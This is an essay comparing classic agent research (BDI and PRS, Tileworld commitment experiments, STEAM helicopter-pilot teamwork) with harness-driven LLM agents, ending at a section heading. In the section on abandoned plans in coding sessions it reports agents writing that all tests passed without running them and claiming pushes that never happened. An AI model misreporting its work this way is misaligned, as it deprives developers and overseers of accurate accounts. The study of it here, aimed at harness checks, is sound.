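# What agent research of 1995–2010 on autonomy and teamwork offers builders of LLM agents

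## Software agents before and after large language models

A software agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions toward goals without step-by-step direction. Researchers in artificial intelligence were building such programs in the 1980s, decades before the large language models (LLMs) that drive today's best-known ones. They never agreed on a definition. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey that fixed much of the field's vocabulary, pass on a colleague's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers in the way that "what is intelligence?" embarrasses AI as a whole. They settled on four properties:

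- autonomy: the program operates without direct intervention by people and has some control over its own actions and internal state;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
- proactiveness: it pursues goals and takes the initiative, as well as responding to events;
- social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people.

These properties exclude a lot of software. In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) did not count a thermostat as an agent, or a Unix program that displays an icon when mail arrives. Both sense and act without supervision, but neither has any flexibility in how it meets its purpose. They also excluded MYCIN, a program that diagnosed blood infections, because it did not interact directly with an environment. A person typed in the findings and MYCIN returned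 advice. By contrast, Botti (2025), who warns today's builders against repeating earlier work in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, uses a thermostat as his simplest example of an agent.

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in a common environment and affect each other's results. Typically, each agent has incomplete information or limited abilities, and no single program controls the whole system. Jennings and colleagues summarized the difference from ordinary modular software with the slogan "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." In a conventional program, a procedure runs whenever another component calls it, whereas an agent can refuse a request.

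### Four lines of work

Expectations for software agents were high in the 1990s. Three years after Wooldridge and Jennings quoted a consultancy's forecast of an agent industry worth $3.5 billion by 2000, Jennings and colleagues reported fears of a backlash like the one AI had suffered in the 1980s. Much of the research money came from governments, often from military and space agencies, and the test problems reflect those agencies' interests.

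An agent built on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model stores separately what it believes, what it wants and what it has committed itself to doing. These commitments, called intentions, are goals or plans that the agent keeps until it has a reason to drop them. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human practical reasoning. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, built it into the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) at SRI International, a research institute in California. They tried PRS on a robot, Flakey, in the role of an astronaut's assistant that might have to abandon fetching a wrench when a thruster failed. The US Office of Naval Research, NASA, the System Development Foundation and the company FMC funded this work. Georgeff then continued it in Melbourne with support from an Australian government research program. There, Rao and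 Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, described an air-traffic management system being tested at Sydney airport. In both phases, the aim was a program that acts sensibly even when the world changes while it is still working out what to do.

Teamwork theory began with the question of what makes a group of people a team. Drivers in a convoy are a team, but drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though they coordinate through signs and rules. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) attributed the difference to certain mental states that team members share. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990), from the University of Toronto and SRI, had already formally defined joint commitment to a goal. This work led to the concept of joint intention, a team's shared commitment to an action. Under a joint intention, a member who learns that the action is finished, impossible or pointless must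 tell the rest. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed a parallel theory of SharedPlans, in which members agree on a method, possibly an incomplete one, and support each other's parts. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) drew on both theories for STEAM, a general teamwork program funded by ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and used mainly by simulated helicopter pilots in military training exercises.

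Research on adjustable autonomy aimed to let the division of decisions between agent and person change while the work went on. *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning* describes a system whose designers fixed that division in advance. In it, Georgeff and Ingrand applied PRS to faults in the space shuttle's thrusters, with NASA funding and a simulator in place of the shuttle. When the program concluded that a valve should close, it asked an astronaut to move the switch and then checked an indicator to confirm the result. In the late 1990s, NASA groups pursued adjustable autonomy for spacecraft and life-support equipment, whose crews might need to take back control of one part and leave the rest running. Tambe's group at the University of Southern California, again with Pentagon money, studied the problem in an office, where software assistants had to judge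 whether to move a meeting on their own or ask first.

Mixed-initiative interaction is joint work in which either the person or the program may take the next step, ask or interrupt. Jennings and colleagues contrast it with the usual interface, such as a word processor that does only what its user explicitly commands. They cite Nicholas Negroponte's observation that replacing a sick secretary with Albert Einstein as a temp would make no difference, because the job depends on shared knowledge rather than intelligence. Company laboratories did much of this work. Microsoft Research built LookOut, a calendar assistant, and Mitsubishi Electric's laboratory built Collagen, a toolkit for programs that follow and join in a user's plan. NASA used the approach to plan the daily activities of its Mars rovers.

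### How an LLM agent works

In an LLM agent, a large language model makes the decisions and uses tools in a loop. The model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It retains nothing from one call to the next. Ordinary code around the model, called the harness, runs the tools, keeps records and limits what the model may do.

When a programmer asks for a bug fix, for example, the harness sends the model the request, standing instructions, and the name, purpose and arguments of each available tool. The model replies with a tool call, perhaps a search of the code for a function. The harness checks that the call is well formed and permitted. For riskier actions, it may first show an approval prompt, a request for a person's permission. It then runs the search, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model, which chooses the next step. The loop ends when the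 model returns an answer instead of a tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or expense. Tools can include command lines, web browsers, databases and laboratory instruments. Many harnesses connect to them through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for describing tools to a model.

The context window is the most text that a model can take in at one time. When a long job exceeds it, the harness summarizes the older part of the record, or saves notes in files and retrieves the ones that look relevant. Either way, the window loses some detail, which cannot affect the next decision unless something brings it back.

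Many harnesses also let a model start subagents. A subagent is another loop of the same kind, with its own context window and a narrower task, and the parent usually sees only the report it sends back. This saves space in the parent's window and lets several parts of a job proceed at once. It is unclear whether this makes a multi-agent system in the 1998 sense, since a subagent that cannot decline its task looks a lot like a procedure call. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) reports a suspicion among older researchers that many systems sold as multi-agent lack real autonomy and real social interaction. Still, subagents raise the old coordination problems, because two that edit the same files can ruin each other's work.

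Of the four properties from 1995, reactivity fits LLM agents least well. PRS checked for newly relevant plans whenever a belief entered its database, so an alarm could interrupt it in the middle of a task. An LLM receives no input between calls. If a colleague changes a file while an agent waits on a long test, the agent cannot respond until the harness passes the change to the model, which a simple harness never does.

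### Hand-written rules and trained models

The engineers who built the shuttle program entered the malfunction procedures much as the operating manuals gave them, as plans in graph form, each with a condition stating when it applied. Tambe's simulated pilots used about 300 general rules on teamwork, on top of flying and fighting behavior that the researchers worked out with human pilots. All of this took skilled labor, and Bădică and colleagues call the resulting "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" the main obstacle to wider use of such systems. A language model is instead trained on enormous amounts of text, which gives it some knowledge of valves, tax law and Python before it is given any job.

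A language model's knowledge is harder to correct than that of a rule-based agent, which an engineer can update by changing an entry in its database. Bădică and colleagues point out that a model has no such entry. A fact typed into a prompt lasts only for the session and doesn't change the model, and retraining is slow and costly. This is right about the model alone but slightly overstated for an agent, because a harness can load a file of notes at the start of every session, and anyone can edit the file. This restores much of the convenience of editing a database, but doesn't guarantee that the model will act on what the file contains.

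The two kinds of agent also fail in different ways. A rule-based agent tends to stall, or to carry on as if nothing had happened, when it meets a situation its designers did not foresee. Before STEAM, Tambe's pilot agents coordinated through plans written for each case. In one exercise, every helicopter in a company ran out of ammunition and the company failed to infer that its mission was over. The researchers first added more special-purpose plans. This did not work well, because they could write a plan for a failure only after it had occurred in a run, and more complex missions kept producing new failures.

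An LLM agent seldom stalls because it lacks a rule, since the model can produce a plausible next step in almost any situation. This lets the agent handle a wide range of tasks, but it also leads to its typical failure, a step that reads well but is wrong, such as calling a function that does not exist or reporting success on a test it never ran. The error stays in the record, and later steps build on it. Because the model's output is partly random, the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, which makes a fault harder to reproduce than a missing rule.

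PRS kept its beliefs, goals, plans and intentions in separate structures that an engineer could read. In the shuttle program, the expression (position v1 cl) recorded a belief that valve v1 was closed, and the same expression preceded by an exclamation mark was a goal to close it. An engineer who halted the program while it was closing the valve would find a list of intentions, which might include a check on a suspicious indicator, suspended until the indicator agreed with the switch or ten seconds had passed. Bădică and colleagues call such knowledge-based systems a "glass box" and the language model a "black box".

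LLM agents leave a long transcript of tool calls and results, often with a written plan in plain English, which an outsider may well find easier to follow than a page of logic. But the plan is text that the model produced earlier. No interpreter makes the agent follow it, and the written reasoning need not match the computation that selected the action. Developers could read every rule in the older agent systems, but the systems could still surprise them. Tambe reports that planned coordination worked with two or three pilots, but that significant numbers of unanticipated interactions appeared as the number of pilots grew and the missions became more complex.

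### What counts as a correspondence

Similarities between older software agents and LLM agents are easier to find than to evaluate. An old system and a new one may share a problem, a mechanism or a measured finding, and evidence that they share one of these does not establish that they share the others.

The duty to inform teammates illustrates all three. Simulated pilots and coding agents share a problem if teams of both waste effort when one member learns that a common goal is out of reach and doesn't tell the others. Records of such failures from both kinds of team are enough to show that the problem is shared.

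STEAM has a rule that applies whenever an agent privately believes a fact that ends the team's goal and that fact is not yet a mutual belief, meaning something that every member believes, believes the others believe, and so on. The rule generates a candidate message, which the agent sends unless the estimated drawbacks of sending it outweigh the expected harm of silence. Telling LLM agents in a prompt to keep each other informed has the same aim but is a different mechanism, because the model might not follow the instruction. A harness that detects an abandoned task and posts the notice itself is much closer to STEAM's rule.

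A finding is shared only if someone has measured the effect in both older software agents and LLM agents and got results that point the same way, which is rare. Tambe's largest team had sixteen members and flew in a simulator. An improvement there is a good reason to run the experiment on coding agents, but it cannot replace that experiment.

Of the three verdicts these comparisons support, "rediscovered" applies to an old idea if today's builders use its mechanism or have reached its finding, whether or not they read the earlier work. *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* (Wooldridge, 2026) gives the example of co-Scientist, a DeepMind system for complex problems. It has a structure that multi-agent researchers envisaged decades ago, in which a team of experts, each with separate knowledge, works on a problem none could solve alone. The mechanism matches the old idea, but the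 match does not show how much dividing the labor improves the results.

An idea counts as ignored if the problem it addressed persists and its solution still fits, but current systems don't use it. For example, the duty to inform is ignored when a harness lets one agent give up its share of a program and doesn't notify the others.

An idea is obsolete if newer technology has removed the problem it addressed or handles that problem better. Translating a shuttle manual into plan graphs by hand just to get its contents into the machine is obsolete, because a language model can read the manual as written. But an operator who needs the valves to move in one guaranteed order still has good reason to write that order as code.

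## PRS and the BDI model: when an agent should keep or drop a plan

### Why a limited reasoner commits itself

The argument for giving a program intentions starts from the fact that reasoning takes time. In decision theory, an agent compares all the available courses of action and takes the one with the highest expected value, but the world can change before it finishes the calculation. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned Bratman's philosophy into a design for agents with limited time to reason. In their design, a major role of a plan is to reduce how much further reasoning the agent has to do.

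One of their examples is a person who has decided to attend a meeting. She now only has to work out how to get there on time, and she can ignore any option that would make her miss it. She can also take her attendance for granted when she plans the rest of her day. A plan need not be complete. Someone who intends to buy a book can leave open whether to pay by card or in cash, since details fixed far in advance often turn out to be useless.

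In the proposed architecture, a filter compares each new option with the agent's existing plans and discards the ones that conflict. This helps only if filtering takes much less computation than deliberating. Because the agent made its plans with incomplete information, Bratman and colleagues added an override, a set of conditions under which the agent considers a conflicting option anyway. If the override is too sensitive, the agent keeps stopping to deliberate, often only to confirm the plan it already had, and if it is too insensitive, the agent continues with plans that brief deliberation would have led it to change.

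Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), approached the same problem through formal logic, by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. They defined an intention as a kind of persistent goal. As Agent Communications Vault's *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, an online summary, gives the definition, the agent pursues such a goal until it has achieved it, knows that it is impossible or no longer has a reason for it. Losing track of the goal doesn't qualify, and neither does finding something more interesting to do. The logic concerns the agent's beliefs, however, and beliefs can be wrong. An agent that mistakenly concludes that it has fixed a bug can drop the goal without breaking any rule. (Joint intentions extend this definition to teams.)

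### The interpreter loop

Rao and Georgeff described two unsatisfactory ways to act in a changing world. An agent using decision theory recalculates after every change, which can use up the time it needs for acting. An ordinary program runs to the end even if its purpose has disappeared. They stored intentions separately to avoid both problems. The agent can act on an intention without recalculating, and other code can remove the intention when circumstances require.

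PRS and its successor, dMARS, work this way. Developers supply a plan library. Each plan has an invocation condition, which is the event that triggers it, and a precondition, which describes the situation in which it can run. The body of the plan lists actions and subgoals. The interpreter then repeats a short cycle:

1. It reads the queue of events and generates options, which are the plans that fit the events and the current beliefs.
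2. It deliberates over the options and adds the selected ones to the agent's intentions.
3. If an intention calls for a basic action at this point, it executes that action.
4. It adds any outside events that have occurred in the meantime to the queue.
5. It drops desires and intentions that the agent has fulfilled, then those that have become impossible.

Suppose an agent responsible for one aircraft learns that a headwind will make the aircraft late. The agent has two plans for that event, one to increase speed and one to shorten the route. The route is already direct, so the second plan's precondition fails. The agent adopts the first plan as an intention and works through its body, checking for new events between actions. The interpreter drops the intention once the estimated arrival time matches the assigned one.

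PRS stores each intention as a stack, with the original plan at the bottom and its subplans on top. Several stacks can run in parallel, and a stack can wait until some condition occurs. To make the cycle fast enough, Rao and Georgeff left much of their own logic out of the working system, because an agent that had to prove theorems about its beliefs before acting might never finish. The system stores beliefs only as simple facts about the present, with no "either/or" or "if/then" statements.

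The fifth step covers two of Cohen and Levesque's grounds for dropping a goal, achievement and impossibility. Developers could make an agent hold its goals more or less firmly than that. A blindly committed agent refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. A single-minded agent accepts changes in its beliefs and drops intentions accordingly, while an open-minded agent accepts changes in both its beliefs and its desires. Rao and Georgeff left the choice among these to the application's developer.

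### What the applications achieved

OASIS, the air-traffic system at Sydney airport, shows what single-minded commitment meant in practice. It had an agent for each arriving aircraft, plus agents that modeled the wind, checked trajectories and arranged the landings, with up to seventy or eighty running at once. The sequencing agent calculated the best landing order and kept to it until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still meet its slot, the agent did not reconsider the whole sequence, as it would have under classical decision theory.

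In 1995, OASIS was receiving live radar data in trials alongside the airport's normal operations. NYU Stern's *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)* describes it as a prototype that advised human controllers. Rao and Georgeff give no figures for delays avoided or for how good its advice was, so the trials are evidence of little more than that the design could be connected to real traffic.

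Rao and Georgeff also list the simulator-tested shuttle program, telecommunications network management, business processes and air-combat modeling as applications, again mostly without results. They do report one for the air-combat model, where developers replaced rules written in FORTRAN with BDI plans and cut the time needed to change the simulated pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day. They attribute this to a language in which users could write tactics directly. The gain is impressive for the people maintaining the program, but it doesn't show that the simulated pilots made better decisions.

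### Bold and cautious agents

Researchers could not use applications like these to determine how often an agent should reconsider its plan, because they could not control conditions such as the weather over Sydney. In *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), Pollack and Ringuette presented an artificial environment whose conditions researchers could vary. A simulated robot moves around a grid, carrying tiles to holes and avoiding obstacles, while objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter chooses. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that commitment to existing goals was effective.

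In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the test in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to manage fuel and build stockpiles, and scored more when the shapes of tiles and holes matched. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs for each combination. The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate. The difference was modest, and it grew as the world changed faster, peaked and then shrank. It was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. Pollack explains that commitment helps less in a slow world because few new options appear and the agent has enough time to consider them. In a fast world, she argues, commitment saves more time, but each missed opportunity matters more because the agent can complete only a few of its tasks.

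In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), Schut and Wooldridge treated planning time as a separate variable, setting it to 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. Their agent moved one square at a time on a 20-by-20 grid and scored by reaching holes before they disappeared. The rate of change ranged from 1 to 80. The bold agent never replanned in the middle of a plan, and the cautious agent replanned before every move. Each trial lasted 15,000 time steps, with 25 trials per setting. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could in principle have achieved.

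When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, and the cautious agent overtook it at a rate of change of about 28. As planning became slower, the cautious agent's performance fell most, because it made a new plan after every step. This fits Pollack's result if the main benefit of commitment is to save thinking time. But saving time doesn't explain why the bold agent did better in slow worlds when planning took no time, since there was none to save.

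Schut and Wooldridge also tested an adaptive agent that decided for itself when to reconsider. It stopped to think when

*d* ≥ *D* / *n*

where *d* is the distance to the hole it was heading for, *D* is the average distance to a square on the grid, and *n* is the estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated. With an average distance of ten squares and two new holes, for example, it would keep going toward a hole three squares away but reconsider one that was eight squares away. When planning was free, this agent beat both fixed policies at every rate of change. When planning was expensive, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It had an advantage that few real agents have, since the experimenters told it how often holes appeared, and that rate never changed during a run.

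### Abandoned plans in coding sessions

Many harnesses give a model a to-do list, which it writes and updates through tool calls, or have it write a plan before it starts, as the coding agent Claude Code does in its plan mode. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises developers to approve a plan only when it names, among other things, the steps, the tests and a way to undo the changes.

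Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined what becomes of such plans in a public collection of 5,851 sessions, in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Most of the sessions used Claude Code. A language model extracted the steps that each agent announced in prose, and the researchers added the entries from its to-do list if it kept one. They then reduced both the plan and the log of tool calls to six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. This let them calculate how far each agent departed from its plan:

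divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

Here *P* is the planned sequence, |*P*| is its length, and LCS(*P*, *L*) is the length of the longest series of actions that appears in the same order in both the plan and the log *L*. A score of 0 means the agent did everything it planned, in order. The average score over 2,646 sessions was 0.357, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps.

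Both figures are rough. The comparison misses some broken plans, because an agent that planned to edit one file but edited another has still performed a write. It can also count a plan as broken when it wasn't, because a step that the extractor invented can look like one that the agent abandoned. When the researchers checked 171 extracted steps by hand, 33 were not in the agent's text.

Departing from the plan also seems to have done little harm. Developers were no more likely to change or remove an agent's code after sessions with high divergence (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect this with Lucy Suchman's 1980s argument that people use plans as resources while acting and are not controlled by them. A coding agent often learns what a job requires only after reading the code, and an agent that never dropped a step would be blindly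 committed. But the measurement cannot distinguish an agent that dropped a step for a good reason from one that forgot it. Cohen and Levesque's conditions make that distinction, and a harness could easily apply them by requiring the model to label each removed item as done, impossible or no longer needed.

The agents' final reports are more worrying. The further a session departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. Some reports also declared success early. One agent wrote that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported sending its changes to a shared repository, but its log contained no such command. These examples come from a sample that the researchers drew to check their scoring method, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. They do show the risk of letting an agent drop a goal once it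 believes it has succeeded. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an interface could flag any claimed outcome that no action in the log would verify. For a coding agent, a harness could also refuse to close an item labeled "tests pass" until a test run had succeeded.

Drift from the goal is harder to catch this way, because the agent completes a task, but not the one the user wanted. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, give the example of an LLM agent that is asked to make an appointment with someone, finds that person unavailable, and books someone else. The example illustrates the failure but doesn't measure it. A BDI agent with the goal of meeting the first person would count that goal as unachieved after this booking. An LLM agent has the request in its context window, but unless a developer adds one, it has no separate goal for the harness to test the result against.

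### Delayed intentions

Some intentions have to wait for the right moment. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something later while busy with other things. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test of it, a board game called Virtual Week, for LLM agents. The agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it chooses an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any earlier task is now due. A task might be to take asthma medication at 21:00, or to book an appointment when a slot opens in an online portal. The agent sees the clock, the email inbox and nine other sources of information only if it asks to. Some tasks are cancelled or rescheduled, and the menu of actions includes decoys.

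The score combines correct actions (TP), actions at the wrong time (FP) and missed actions (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

An agent therefore scores badly if it tries everything at every step or if it never acts. Liu and Gabriel ran eight models with several kinds of support. In one set-up, the agent kept a written ledger of pending tasks. In others, it received reminders to consider checking the hidden sources, either on a fixed schedule or at an interval it chose.

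| Set-up | Mean F1 (%) | Wrong actions, all models | Tasks from an earlier day completed (%) | Changed tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 60.0 | 199 | 44.6 | 37.5 |
| Written ledger | 62.8 | 134 | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| Reminders the agent controls | 65.1 | 178 | 50.0 | 44.4 |
| Reminders every 60 minutes | 56.6 | 422 | 32.1 | 44.4 |
| Reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8 | 489 | 35.7 | 47.2 |
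| Coordinator with three subagents | 45.2 | 273 | 10.7 | 20.8 |

The ledger raised the average by less than three points. It helped six of the eight models and hurt two of the stronger ones, GPT-5.3-Codex and Mistral Large. Its clearest benefit was fewer wrong actions. It did not help with tasks carried over from an earlier day, where a written record should matter most. Results on those tasks fell from 44.6% to 37.5%, but with seven such tasks and eight models, that is a difference of only four tasks. Each model went through the same simulated week once per set-up, so small differences may well be chance.

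Agents that controlled their own reminders had the best results in the table, ahead of agents on a fixed schedule, but much of their lead over the other set-ups comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Without it, the average is about 64% for self-controlled reminders and 65% for the ledger, so the table is weak support for a parallel with the adaptive Tileworld agent. The finding that fixed schedules more than doubled the number of wrong actions is firmer. Constant prompting to check the surroundings led these models to act when nothing was due, a problem that the cautious agents in Tileworld did not have.

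None of the eight set-ups completed more than 16.7% of the tasks that depended on a hidden source other than the clock. PRS could suspend an intention until a condition occurred, and its interpreter checked for the condition so that the reasoning about what to do didn't have to. None of the set-ups uses this mechanism. A timer would handle the asthma medication, and a harness could monitor the booking portal and call the model when a slot opened. An LLM would still have to interpret vaguer cues, such as a neighbor waving from the sidewalk, and update the stored condition when the user changed the task.

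Builders have rediscovered the problem of delayed intentions through psychology. Liu and Gabriel cite a large literature on human memory but none of the BDI work. Later in the same year, *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) used their benchmark to evaluate a dedicated method, PRO-MEMORY. Having the harness itself monitor waiting intentions is an ignored solution that still fits the kind of agents Liu and Gabriel tested.

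### Does a written plan work as an intention?

Unlike PRS, an LLM agent has no interpreter that makes it carry out its plan. Dignum and Dignum conclude that agents built on language models typically lack commitment mechanisms. They are right about enforcement, but a written plan might still serve some of the functions of an intention.

Bratman gave intentions three roles in reasoning: they set problems to solve, rule out conflicting options and prompt the agent to check whether it has succeeded. A written plan can fill the first role, since an item such as "update the login page" gives the model a definite problem to work on. It fills the second less well, because an item makes conflicting actions less likely only to the extent that the model takes it into account. The third role can be unreliable too, because the model usually ticks off its own items, and models have reported running tests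 that never ran.

The overlap between plans and actions in coding sessions is weak evidence that the plans have any effect, because the same model, given the same request, might have taken most of the same steps without writing them down. A better test is to run agents with and without the plan. The ledger comparison in Liu and Gabriel's benchmark comes close to this and suggests a small average benefit that varies by model. On this evidence, a written plan is a reminder that the model often follows. It becomes something like an intention when code outside the model keeps the list, reminds the model of unfinished items and requires a reason before removing one.

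### The plan library and the timing of reconsideration

The hand-written plan library is obsolete as a source of know-how, as is the hand-translated shuttle manual. But some LLM agents still use libraries of routines. Bădică and colleagues describe agents, such as Voyager, that build up collections of skills for later use, so developers don't have to write most of them.

But a plan library also limited what an agent could do. The aircraft agents in OASIS could choose only among fuel-efficient trajectories, because their developers had left the others out. Dignum and Dignum note that a traditional flight-booking agent can search all the routes within a set corridor and then give up, so it will never try to fly someone from Amsterdam to Paris by way of Rome. An LLM agent can usually find something else to try, which makes it more useful but also makes it less clear when it should stop. Developers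 who no longer write plans still have to write those limits somewhere, and a limit in the harness is more dependable than one in the prompt.

When an agent should reconsider its plan is still an open question, but the consequences of reconsidering have changed. Tileworld agents lost little more than time when they changed plans, whereas a coding agent that rethinks its design halfway through may have to throw away hours of edits. Keeping to a plan can preserve that work and also avoid long stretches of reasoning. It does not reduce the number of model calls, because the harness calls the model before every action whether or not anything has changed.

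The Tileworld results therefore can't simply be applied to LLM agents, and the newer studies don't replace them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich observed sessions as they happened, and Liu and Gabriel used a single fixed week. Neither study varied how fast the world changed or how long it took to make a new plan, the two quantities that determined whether bold or cautious agents did better in Tileworld. A comparable experiment with coding agents would need a codebase into which other people's changes arrive at a controlled rate. Experimenters could set the harness to make some agents replan after every change, others after each completed item and others only when a step fails, and then compare the finished software and the cost of producing it.

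## STEAM: teams of simulated helicopter pilots, 1995–1997

### Nine failures of hand-written coordination

An agent that works alone can drop a goal as soon as it has a good reason to, but in a team, the other members may still be relying on that goal. Milind Tambe's group ran into this problem while building pilots for a military training simulator. In a typical mission, a company of up to eight attack helicopters flew 25 to 50 kilometers to a holding point. One or two scouts went ahead to check the battle position, from which the company would attack. The other pilots waited for the scouts' report, moved up, fired from behind cover and flew home with the scouts.

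*Teamwork in Real-world, Dynamic Environments* (Tambe, 1996) describes the first version of these pilots. Each had about 1,000 rules, including fixed steps for coordinating with an assigned partner. In a three-day exercise in October 1995, with up to 400 agents on the simulated battlefield, their helicopter tactics were adequate but their teamwork was not.

In his 1997 article on STEAM, Tambe lists nine failures from demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996. In two of them, a pilot knew something important and didn't tell the others. A commander broke off an engagement and flew back to base, leaving its company at the battle position. Another pilot shot an enemy vehicle that the company was trying to avoid, and the company planned an unnecessary detour around it.

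Three companies never got started properly. In one, a pilot processed its orders before its teammates did and flew off while they were still at base. In another, the commander sent instructions to pilots that were busy with other tasks, so the instructions never reached them and they could not choose appropriate actions. The third accidentally shared radio channels with another company, and it hung indefinitely after interference wiped out its commander's first message.

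In the remaining four cases, the pilots did not notice that their plan could no longer work. In one, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the company waited indefinitely for the scout's report. In another, a scout was the only pilot to reach the holding point. It checked the battle position anyway and then waited for the rest of the company, which no longer existed. In a third, the orders assigned nobody to scout, so everyone waited. In the ninth failure, the company ran out of ammunition but did not conclude that its mission was over.

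Tambe traced these failures to the pilots' plans. A plan such as "engage the enemy" listed what one pilot should do but didn't record that the engagement was a team activity or who else was taking part. A pilot therefore had no general way to work out whom to tell when the activity ended.

### The duty to share a private discovery

STEAM gave the pilots an explicit model of teamwork, based mainly on the theory of joint intentions. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Hector J. Levesque et al.'s On Acting Together*, explains why a team's intention can't be defined as an individual's intention with mutual beliefs in place of private ones. Mutual beliefs are by definition the same for every member, so they can't describe the case in which one member alone learns that the goal is finished or out of reach.

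The theory handles this case with two definitions. Let Θ be a team, *p* the completion of a team action, and *q* a condition that must hold for the action to be worth doing. The team has a joint persistent goal, written JPG(Θ, *p*, *q*), if:

1. the members mutually believe that *p* is currently false;
2. they mutually know that they all want *p* to become true eventually;
3. they mutually believe that each of them holds *p* as a weak goal, and will do so until they mutually know that *p* is true, impossible or irrelevant (because *q* is false).

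A member μ holds a weak goal, written WAG(μ, *p*, Θ, *q*), if it either believes that *p* is false and wants *p* to become true, or has privately discovered that *p* is true, impossible or irrelevant and is committed to making this discovery a mutual belief. A joint intention is a joint persistent goal to complete an action, together with the mutual belief that the team is carrying it out.

The commander lacked the second half of the weak goal. When it concluded that the engagement was over, it could stop fighting. A joint intention would then also have obliged it to bring its company to the same conclusion. An individual intention, as Cohen and Levesque defined it, carries no such obligation. The same obligation would have made the pilot that shot the enemy vehicle tell its company that the detour was now pointless.

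To enforce the duty, STEAM gave each pilot a record of the team's mutual beliefs, separate from its private ones. A pilot could end a team plan only by updating this team record, which normally meant sending a message first. For instance, if a pilot saw tanks on the way home, it broadcast their location and told the company to end the flight plan and evade, rather than swerving away on its own. This rule also made tactics easier to change. When military experts asked for the company to evade enemy vehicles instead of flying over them, the programmers added the maneuvers and one new condition for ending the flight plan, and STEAM's existing rules handled the coordination.

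*Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) rediscovers this mechanism. It proposes software that registers, monitors and retires intentions across several agents while they run. According to the paper, none of the older methods, such as having agents bid for tasks, tracks intentions in this way. That is true of bidding, but STEAM's pilots were already monitoring and ending joint intentions during their missions in 1997.

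This mechanism would be harder to copy with LLM agents. STEAM's pilots all had the same rules, so "engage" ended under the same conditions for all of them, but LLM agents usually get their goals in plain English. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026), which draws on joint intentions and SharedPlans, warns that writing a goal down doesn't ensure that participants interpret it compatibly or that it stays current. Two coding agents could agree to "finish the login page" and still disagree about whether it is finished. A harness that enforced the duty to inform would need a more definite condition, such as a set of tests that must pass.

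### Request and confirm

A team also needs a way to enter into a joint intention. STEAM used a protocol from the work of Ira Smith and Philip Cohen:

1. The leader broadcasts a request to carry out a team plan. It also takes on a persistent weak goal, which commits it to the plan and to the duty to inform before the team has agreed. If the team has not formed the joint intention within a time limit, the leader repeats the request.
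2. The other members wait for the request. Each then broadcasts a confirmation in turn and takes on the same persistent weak goal.
3. Once every member has confirmed, the joint intention is in place and the team can start.

With this protocol, the eager pilot could not leave base before its teammates had confirmed. The leader could also repeat a request if a busy pilot missed it or radio interference blocked it. In the theory, any member can prevent the joint intention from forming by refusing. But STEAM's pilots always accepted the leader's choice in the end, because Tambe left negotiation for later work.

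Repeating a message does not guarantee mutual belief if messages can get lost. Suppose the leader receives a pilot's confirmation. The leader now knows that the pilot got the request, but the pilot doesn't know that its confirmation arrived. If the leader acknowledges it, the leader can't be sure that the acknowledgment arrived, and so on without end. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses analyzed this problem in 1990, and Tambe left it open. STEAM could make a breakdown less likely but could not give its teams the mutual belief that the theory requires.

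Even when an LLM agent's confirmation arrives, it may be unreliable. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise things their deployment doesn't allow them to do, such as acting on a later event when they won't be running at the time. When one of STEAM's pilots confirmed a plan, its rules also recorded the commitment and governed what it did next. The word "confirmed" in a model's output has no such effect unless the harness provides it.

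In *Toward Team-Oriented Programming* (1999), Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues moved STEAM's rules into wrappers, separate programs that each managed an existing agent, much as a harness surrounds a model. This let them combine at least eleven agents, written in four programming languages, into a team for a simulated evacuation. Developers described what each agent could do, and the programming tool warned anyone who gave an agent a role it could not perform. A harness could apply the same check before it accepts an LLM agent's promise.

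### SharedPlans and missing teammates

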